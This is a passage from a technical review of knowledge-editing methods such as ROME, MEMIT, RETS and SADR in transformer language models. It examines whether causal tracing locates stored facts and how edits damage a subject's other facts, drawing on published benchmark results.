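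Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more specific way this can happen. They show that an intervention on part of a state can change the output through a "dormant parallel pathway", which the model does not normally use. They connect this effect mathematically to rank-one editing and offer it as an explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing.

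Storage could also be redundant. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", which resembles the original conjecture that any middle MLP could hold a given fact. They find this surprising because a transformer's layers are not interchangeable and later layers depend on receiving the right input. Hochman and colleagues found alternative sets of layers that can produce the same attribute. They propose that an edit succeeds by altering a necessary step in processing the subject, whether or not the fact is stored at that step.

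The fact-erasure experiments by Hase and colleagues don't distinguish overriding from redundancy. Removing one copy of a redundant fact should leave the answer intact, but they erased facts by training the weights to make the right answer less likely, and any layer can learn to suppress an answer that other layers still supply. A better test would delete the link between key and value without training the layer to suppress the answer.

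### The missing comparison with random locations

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example of how successful edits can mislead. It examines truthfulness, rather than individual facts, in Alpaca-7B, a model based on Llama. Earlier work had used linear classifiers to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to their outputs. When Wang and Veitch applied this method to random sets of 16 heads, it worked much less well, which seemed to confirm that the selected heads were special.

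Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible intervention for each set of heads. At the selected heads, it worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads, but trained interventions at random heads were often just as good. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the result of training all the heads. None of the five stood out in the classifier test.

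A general tendency to tell the truth may be easier to induce from many places than a particular fact, and the study did not edit MLPs. The lesson still applies to ROME, because ROME also finds its value by optimisation. A high success rate at one layer is evidence that the fact is stored there only if the same optimisation does worse elsewhere. Hase and colleagues found little difference in success between layers over most of GPT-J.

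Meng and colleagues did find that the choice of token matters, since edits before or after the last subject token generalised poorly, affected other subjects, or both. However, both accounts of retrieval predict this. A key taken at "Beats" would also match other names that begin with that word, and a key taken at "by" would depend on how the question is worded. The last subject token is the best place to edit a fact about a particular company, whether the token's vector contains the owner or only identifies the company.

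Another approach is to test methods for locating facts without editing the model. In *KLoB*, Ju, Ma and colleagues (2023) propose that a reliable method should find the same parameters for different wordings of a fact, find more similar parameters for related facts than for unrelated ones, and single out no parameters for a string of random words. They built a dataset for these tests but reported no results. Their first criterion assumes that storage does not depend on the query. If Chen and colleagues are right that different wordings use different neurons, a method that correctly locates those neurons would fail this criterion.

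### Editing from the side of the relation

ROME takes its key from the subject, but the same algebra works with a key from the relation. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) uses a relation key, chooses which layers to edit by tracing the relation, and reports precise edits that generalise. If edits with either key can change a fact, successful subject-keyed edits don't by themselves show that the unedited model looks facts up by subject.

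In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared editing facts through the subject with editing them through the relation in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They reasoned that both edits should have the same effect, because the subject and relation belong to the same fact. The table shows ROME's success rates on the edited prompts, with the rates for reworded prompts in brackets.

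| Model and side edited | Test from the subject's side | Test from the relation's side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, subject | 99.9% (96.6%) | 96.1% (74.5%) |
| GPT-2 XL, relation | 27.9% (28.1%) | 100.0% (84.5%) |
| GPT-J, subject | 100.0% (99.5%) | 91.4% (74.5%) |
| GPT-J, relation | 31.0% (31.9%) | 100.0% (96.0%) |

Edits from the subject's side mostly carried over to the other test, while edits from the relation's side did not. Wei and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge about subjects and relations separately.

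The asymmetry is hard to interpret because they do not explain how the test prompts for the two sides differ. It also isn't specific to ROME's keys. Editing GPT-2 XL from the relation's side gave 23.9% on the subject's side with fine-tuning and 22.3% with MEND, an editor that uses a trained network to calculate weight changes. Meng and colleagues measured 22.2% in GPT-2 XL without any edit. If the tests are comparable, most relation-side edits had almost no effect on the subject-side prompts, which may be due more to those prompts than to separate stores.

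Wei and colleagues also ran causal tracing with noise on the relation's tokens. Important states appeared in early layers at those tokens, in middle attention layers at the last relation token, and in upper MLPs at the final position. They infer that attention stores a significant part of relational knowledge. But under both accounts, attention has to carry the relation to the final position. Their result does show that where the important states appear depends on which part of the prompt is corrupted, so adding noise only to the subject can't locate everything involved in recalling a fact.

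### Choosing layers in newer models

Recent work largely supports Hase and colleagues, although much of it compares averages over layers instead of individual facts. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up research that tested more models and again found that the choice of layer predicted editing success better than tracing did. The paper proposes using the gradients for both the old and the new answer to choose layers.

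How well tracing predicts where edits succeed also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the average tracing effect in each part of the network with the success of edits there. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked well in layers with weak tracing effects. Two other localisation methods agreed with tracing in both models, so a faulty trace is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers therefore chose where to edit by trying different tokens and layers.

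In Gemma 3, a model that processes images as well as text, the choice of layers to edit made little difference to basic success. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to the last three layers succeeded in 94.8% of cases, compared with 95.2% for layers selected by tracing and 96.0% when the method chose layers separately for each input. On a more demanding measure of generalisation, the scores were 70.9, 75.0 and 76.3. Tracing therefore helped somewhat, but this editor learns its weight changes with a separate network, so the result may not apply to ROME.

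Researchers nevertheless still use causal tracing. *Moir* (2026) traced facts in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 to decide which layers to edit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average effect peaked at layer 4, and the researchers edited layers 2 to 7. Such an average can identify a promising region even if it doesn't show which layer is best for a particular fact. Benz and colleagues' traces on reworded prompts also point to a region rather than a single layer.

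### Where each account would edit

If models enrich the subject independently of the relation, edits should target the MLPs at the last subject token, in the layers before attention extracts the attribute. Since enrichment builds up over several layers, it makes sense to spread the change across them, as MEMIT does. One edit should then work however the question is worded.

If retrieval depends on the query, it would make sense to edit later, where the model has combined subject and relation, and to use a key that reflects both. If the lookup also depends on the wording, the editor would have to include several wordings. An edit at the subject could still produce the desired answer by changing the input to the lookup.

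ROME's high success rate is therefore compatible with both accounts. It shows that a change at the last subject token can control the answer and that a key made without the relation is enough to trigger the change, but the unedited model may have kept the old attribute elsewhere. The accounts make more clearly different predictions about the company's founder or line of business when an edit changes only its owner.

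## What an edit does to the subject's other facts

Suppose an edit makes a model say that Google owns Beats Music. Some other answers should change too, such as who runs the company that owns Beats Music, while answers about who founded Beats Music and what business it is in should stay the same. An edited model can fail by keeping an answer that is now out of date or by changing one that was still right. The second kind of failure matters more for the two accounts of retrieval, because it might show whether a subject's facts share one representation.

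### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark, RippleEdits, that tests for both failures. It contains 2,000 edits based on new Wikidata entries, plus 1,000 about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Edits in the last two groups replace the true attribute with a false one of the same type. The researchers illustrate their six criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

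| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
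| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. An unedited model would therefore score 100% on relation specificity. The table gives the scores for GPT-2 XL after editing, averaged over the three sets of facts.

| Editor | Relation specificity | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II |
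|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 34.4% | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% |
| ROME | 37.6% | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| MEMIT | 39.1% | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% |

Subject aliasing worked much better, scoring at least 86.8% in every setting. An edit made using one of a person's names usually also applies when a prompt uses another, as one would expect if the MLPs at the last subject token respond more to who the person is than to how the name is spelled.

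After ROME edits, GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit.

An edit's failure to update related facts doesn't favour either account. Changing the owner coordinates of a company's vector in the toy enrichment design doesn't affect its other coordinates, and the same is true of changing one pair neuron in the query-dependent design. Related answers would update only if the model worked them out from the edited fact each time, and neither account requires that.

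#### Editing through the prompt

As a baseline, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". This gave the best results on the benchmark. Averaged over the three sets, it beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, and by 29 points on the original 7B LLaMA.

The baseline also did far less damage to other facts. For popular subjects in LLaMA, relation specificity was 78.0% with the new fact in the prompt and 20.6% after a ROME edit. LLaMA can therefore use a changed fact and still answer most other questions about the subject, so changing one fact doesn't have to cause the damage seen with ROME.

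The researchers also sorted 200 of ROME's failures in LLaMA by hand. The model gave the old answer in 20.5%, avoided answering, with text such as "a mystery", in 45%, and produced a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. The sample combines failures on all the criteria, but it shows that edits often disrupt answers instead of leaving the old ones in place.

### Gradient similarity as a predictor

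Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a way to predict which related answers an edit will update. For each fact, they calculated how a small change in every weight would affect the probability of the answer. If $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for the fact to be edited, and $q_y$ and $a_y$ those for a related fact, their measure is

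$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

A high value means the same weight changes would make both answers more likely. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model stores the two facts in similar places.

When two questions are about the same subject, their gradients are similar partly because they share the subject's name. At one MLP output matrix and one position, each gradient is a column times a row, and the row is the key. The cosine between two such gradients is the cosine between their columns times the cosine between their keys. If both questions produce nearly the same key at "Music", only the columns can distinguish them. Each column shows which change to the MLP's output would help the answer, which depends on all the later layers. High similarity can therefore reflect how later layers use the subject's state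 as well as where the model stores the facts.

Qin and colleagues tested the measure with ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. Its correlation with the success of ripple effects reached 0.85. However, they found no significant correlation on the relation specificity and preservation tests, so the measure doesn't predict which facts an edit will damage. They also stress that their evidence is correlational.

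In two of their examples, an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria seems to have promoted the word "Syria" more than it changed his nationality. The edited models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the gradient for "Syria" was much closer to that of the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

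### Damage to other relations

*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often ROME damages a subject's other facts and tried to prevent this by editing at a different position. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that an edit at the last subject token can't be specific to a relation that comes later, because the causal mask stops that token from attending to later ones.

#### Where the relation acts

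Liu and colleagues first ran causal tracing with noise on the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. In "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", for example, this removes the request for a language. They then restored MLP or attention outputs at one position at a time. Restoring them at the last relation token raised the answer's probability by an average across layers of 2.23 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J. Restoring them at any other position raised it by no more than 0.06 points. In Llama 2 7B, the effect was only 0.06 points at the last relation token and 0.01 to 0.02 elsewhere, so the evidence for this model is weak.

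The last relation token in these prompts is also the final position, where one would expect a large effect because the model makes its prediction there. The earlier words "The mother tongue language of" show only a small effect, but "is" can't express a request for a language without them. Restoring a single position may not be enough when the model needs several of these words together.

To see what builds up at the final position, the researchers next collected 200 possible answers for each relation from Wikidata and measured what share of the 50 top-ranked tokens in the vocabulary projection were on the list. In GPT-2 XL, this share rose until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Removing MLP outputs at the final position lowered it much more than removing attention outputs. For "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the top tokens at layer 35 included "English", "Arabic",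 "Spanish", "Sanskrit" and "Hindi".

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model gathers attributes related to the relation at this position and extracts the answer from them. The correct answer was on the Wikidata list for 68% of facts in GPT-2 XL and 83% in GPT-J. As the share of listed tokens rose through the layers, the answer's average rank improved, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 in GPT-2 XL and 0.73 in GPT-J. This is weak evidence for extraction, since any two quantities that rise steadily with depth will correlate. The same pattern could appear if MLPs raise all plausible answers, as Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia, while the information about the particular person comes from elsewhere.

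#### An editor at the final position

Their editing method, RETS, changes an MLP at the final position in a middle-to-late layer, such as layer 36 in GPT-2 XL. The key comes from the whole prompt, so it can reflect both subject and relation. The update resembles ROME's:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,\big((C + K_p K_p^\top)^{-1} k_*\big)^\top$$

The new term $K_p$ contains keys from 20,000 CounterFact prompts at the same position. It penalises changes to the outputs for these prompts, which helps restrict the edit to the intended subject.

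To test relation specificity, Liu and colleagues wrote questions about each subject using relations that don't occur in CounterFact. A fact passed if the model's original answer remained more probable than the inserted one. The table shows this score alongside the scores for rewordings of the edited fact and for the same relation with other subjects.

| Model and editor | Rewordings | Other subjects | Other relations of the subject |
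|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without $K_p$ | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J, RETS | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, RETS | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |

Both methods inserted the edited fact in at least 98% of cases. RETS preserves the subject's other facts much better, but it does worse on rewordings and on other subjects. Models edited with RETS also generate less varied text, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the constraint on other subjects.

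The keys help explain the trade-off. At the final position, keys for the same relation with different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, while keys for rewordings of the edited fact had a similarity of only 0.39. So a key taken at that position depends heavily on the wording and only weakly on the subject. ROME's key, by contrast, identifies the subject but contains no information about the question.

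If an editor's key includes the relation, the edit will be less active when the relation changes. This explains RETS's performance without any assumption about where the unedited model stores its facts. RETS would have this advantage even if attention normally extracted the answer from an enriched subject and the edited MLP played no part in recalling it.

#### Messi's new club

In one example, Liu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that it gave Chinese as Lionel Messi's native language. The ROME edit also changed the model's answer for which team he played for from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua, while the RETS edit left that answer unchanged.

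The relation specificity score could also miss the error in this example. It would only check whether the model gives "FC Barcelona" a higher probability than the inserted answer, "Chinese", so the fact could pass even though the model now names the wrong club. The true share of intact facts may therefore be lower than 41.1% for ROME and 78.5% for RETS. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes comparing likelihoods like this as one of two common ways to measure specificity. The other is to check the edited model's answer against the correct one. RippleEdits checks the generated text, so its scores are stricter in this respect.

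### Excess attention to the edited subject

ROME's edits can also produce answers of the wrong type, such as "The color of Eiffel Tower is New York". Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, where they study why such errors occur. They used 1,683 edits and removed test questions whose answers might reasonably change. For instance, an edit to a man's citizenship might also change his birthplace, but it should not change his gender.

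In 79.7% of cases before editing, GPT-J gave the right answer to a question about another of the subject's relations a higher probability than the answer that was later inserted. After ROME edits, this fell to 11.9%. The inserted answer then had an average probability of 48.4% on these questions, compared with 3.3% for the right answer.

Wang and colleagues found that after an edit, attention heads at the final position often attended much more to the edited subject. Across questions about other relations, the overall change in attention correlated at 0.62 with the probability of the inserted answer. The length of the edited state and its distance from the original state each correlated with that probability at only 0.31.

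They then ran the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights over ten consecutive layers. This reduced the probability of the inserted answer by 54.0% and 89.6% on their two tests. One test asked about the subject's other relations, and the other asked about a different subject after restating the edited fact, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". The edited vector was still available in both tests, so much of the damage depends on how strongly later positions attend to it.

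#### A penalty on attention

Their remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to the search for ROME's new value. The penalty keeps a head's whole attention pattern close to the original. It applies only to heads whose attention from the final position to the edited subject exceeds the maximum for any head in the same layer before the edit.

The table shows how often the right answer about another relation was more probable than the inserted answer, and how the penalty affected success on rewordings.

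| Model | Before editing | ROME | ROME with SADR | Rewordings, without and with SADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 79.7% | 11.9% | 27.8% | 99.6%, 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.7% | 29.4% | 47.7% | 99.5%, 96.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.9% | 34.9% | 56.3% | 97.1%, 94.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 83.8% | 15.1% | 34.9% | 98.8%, 96.1% |

The repair is worthwhile but far from complete, and it weakens the edit more than the last column indicates. In GPT-J, it lowered the new answer's average probability under rewordings from 76.9% to 53.7%, although the new answer usually remained more probable than the old one. Wang and colleagues suggest that some damage remains because edits may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject.

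#### Why the search produces this effect

ROME's search can make the new answer probable by increasing the attention the subject's state receives. Wang and colleagues tested how much ROME relies on this by preventing the search from optimising the attention weights in 100 edits to GPT-2 XL.

For about half of the facts, the search still found a vector that gave the new answer a probability above 95%. With these vectors, specificity was 40.3%, compared with 16.0% for ordinary ROME edits and 56.0% before editing. For the remaining facts, the restricted search succeeded in only 71.4% of cases, compared with 98.4% for ordinary ROME. The harder a fact was to insert under the restriction, the more ordinary ROME tended to change attention when inserting it (correlation 0.748).

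Wang and colleagues conclude that ROME often "hard-codes" a new answer instead of integrating it naturally. The specificity test shows that editing at the same position can have very different side effects depending on what the search is allowed to change. However, it used questions about other subjects, so it doesn't directly measure damage to the edited subject's facts.

### Two edits to one subject

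An editor that identifies a fact only by its subject should also have trouble making two edits about the same subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a new dataset averaging 4.9 facts per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact.

The researchers compared sequences of edits in which the first and last concerned the same subject with sequences in which they concerned different subjects. With ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET, models retained the first edit much less well when the last one was about the same subject. Performance also fell when the researchers inserted facts about one subject in a batch. Methods that were less effective to begin with, including fine-tuning and editing knowledge neurons, showed little difference.

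Duan and colleagues found that the keys for two facts about one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1. In ROME, the second edit therefore requires $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ for almost the same key as the first, so it replaces the first edit's value. The earlier fact survives only if the new value happens to preserve it, and nothing in the search for that value explicitly favors this.

MEMIT blends the two edits when it inserts them together. Suppose both facts have exactly the same key $k$ and need changes $r_1$ and $r_2$ in a layer's output. With $c = k^\top C_0^{-1}k$, MEMIT's formula gives

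$$\Delta k = \frac{c}{1+2c}\,(r_1 + r_2)$$

Even when $c$ is large, each fact gets only about half of the change it needs, plus half of the change intended for the other fact. If only one fact were edited, it would get a fraction $c/(1+c)$ of the change it needs, which approaches 1 as $c$ grows.

The editor causes this interference, which is compatible with normal storage at the subject. In the toy enrichment design, one key also retrieves several attributes, but the layer stores their sum, which an editor could update by changing only the coordinates for one relation. Duan and colleagues don't offer a comprehensive solution.

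### Newer editors

One possible remedy is to edit at the subject but include the relation in the key. In a left-to-right model, this works only if the relation comes before the subject, but masked diffusion models don't have this limitation.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* adapts MEMIT in this way, computing the key at the last subject token from the complete prompt, including the relation and the masked answer. In both LLaDA and Dream, edits worked best at this position, remained effective at the first subject token and became much less effective after the subject. This suggests the subject is a good place to edit even when the model can already combine it with the relation there. But the main specificity test used other subjects with the same relation, so it can't show whether the additional information in the key protects the edited subject's other facts.

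Other recent work still focuses on the subject. *SCAN* (2026) selects features to edit in models such as Qwen3 8B, and finds that those active at the last subject token are the most distinctive for a particular edit. Researchers also test more often now for damage to other relations. Both *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) evaluate relation specificity with RippleEdits.

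### A shared representation or a crude edit?

Both accounts predict that an edit will damage the subject's other facts, so such damage doesn't favor relation-agnostic enrichment. If one vector contains the owner, founder and business of Beats Music, overwriting part of it could easily damage the rest. The query-dependent account predicts damage because every later lookup uses the same vector to identify the company.

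The toy enrichment design also shows why the result depends on the editor. The vector for Beats Music is $(1,0,1,0)$, with the first two coordinates for its owner (Apple, Google) and the last two for its business (music, video). At least three different vectors would make Google the owner:

| Edited vector | What the edit does | Likely answer about the business |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,1,1,0)$ | Replaces only the owner | music |
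| $(0,1,0,1)$ | Turns Beats Music into YouTube | video |
| $(0,20,1,0)$ | Makes the signal for Google extremely strong | Google, if the selector is imperfect |

In the last case, a selector that reduced the unwanted coordinates to a tenth of their size would leave Google with a score of 2 and music with a score of 1. The vector would still contain the original attribute, but the model would give the wrong answer. ROME's search rewards all three solutions for producing "Google", and its single-prompt penalty may not exclude the second or third.

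Published errors resemble both kinds of unwanted solution. When an edited model placed Messi at Shanghai Shenhua, the edit seemed to have changed his broader identity, since the model output a Chinese club instead of repeating "Chinese". "The color of Eiffel Tower is New York" looks more like the result of an overly strong signal. The high average probability of inserted answers in GPT-J suggests that this second kind of error is common, while the Messi case is a single example of the first.

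Several comparisons also suggest that the editing method is a major source of the damage. For single edits to GPT-2 XL, Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT preserved 61.3% of other facts by their measure and ROME 41.1%, though both use keys based on the subject. MEMIT also generalised less well, so part of its advantage may come from making weaker edits. Restoring the original attention weights reduced the inserted answer's influence without removing the edited vector. In the small models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on artificial facts, changing the code for one attribute in a subject's embedding mostly left the answers for other relations intact, so a shared representation doesn't make widespread damage inevitable.

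Even with the attention penalty, relation specificity remained far below its original level, so ROME may still erase some of the subject's old attributes as well as interfere with their retrieval. One test would be to fit linear maps for other relations before an edit, then apply them to the subject's edited state. If a map still produced "music" while the model answered "Google", the edit would have interfered with retrieval without erasing the attribute.
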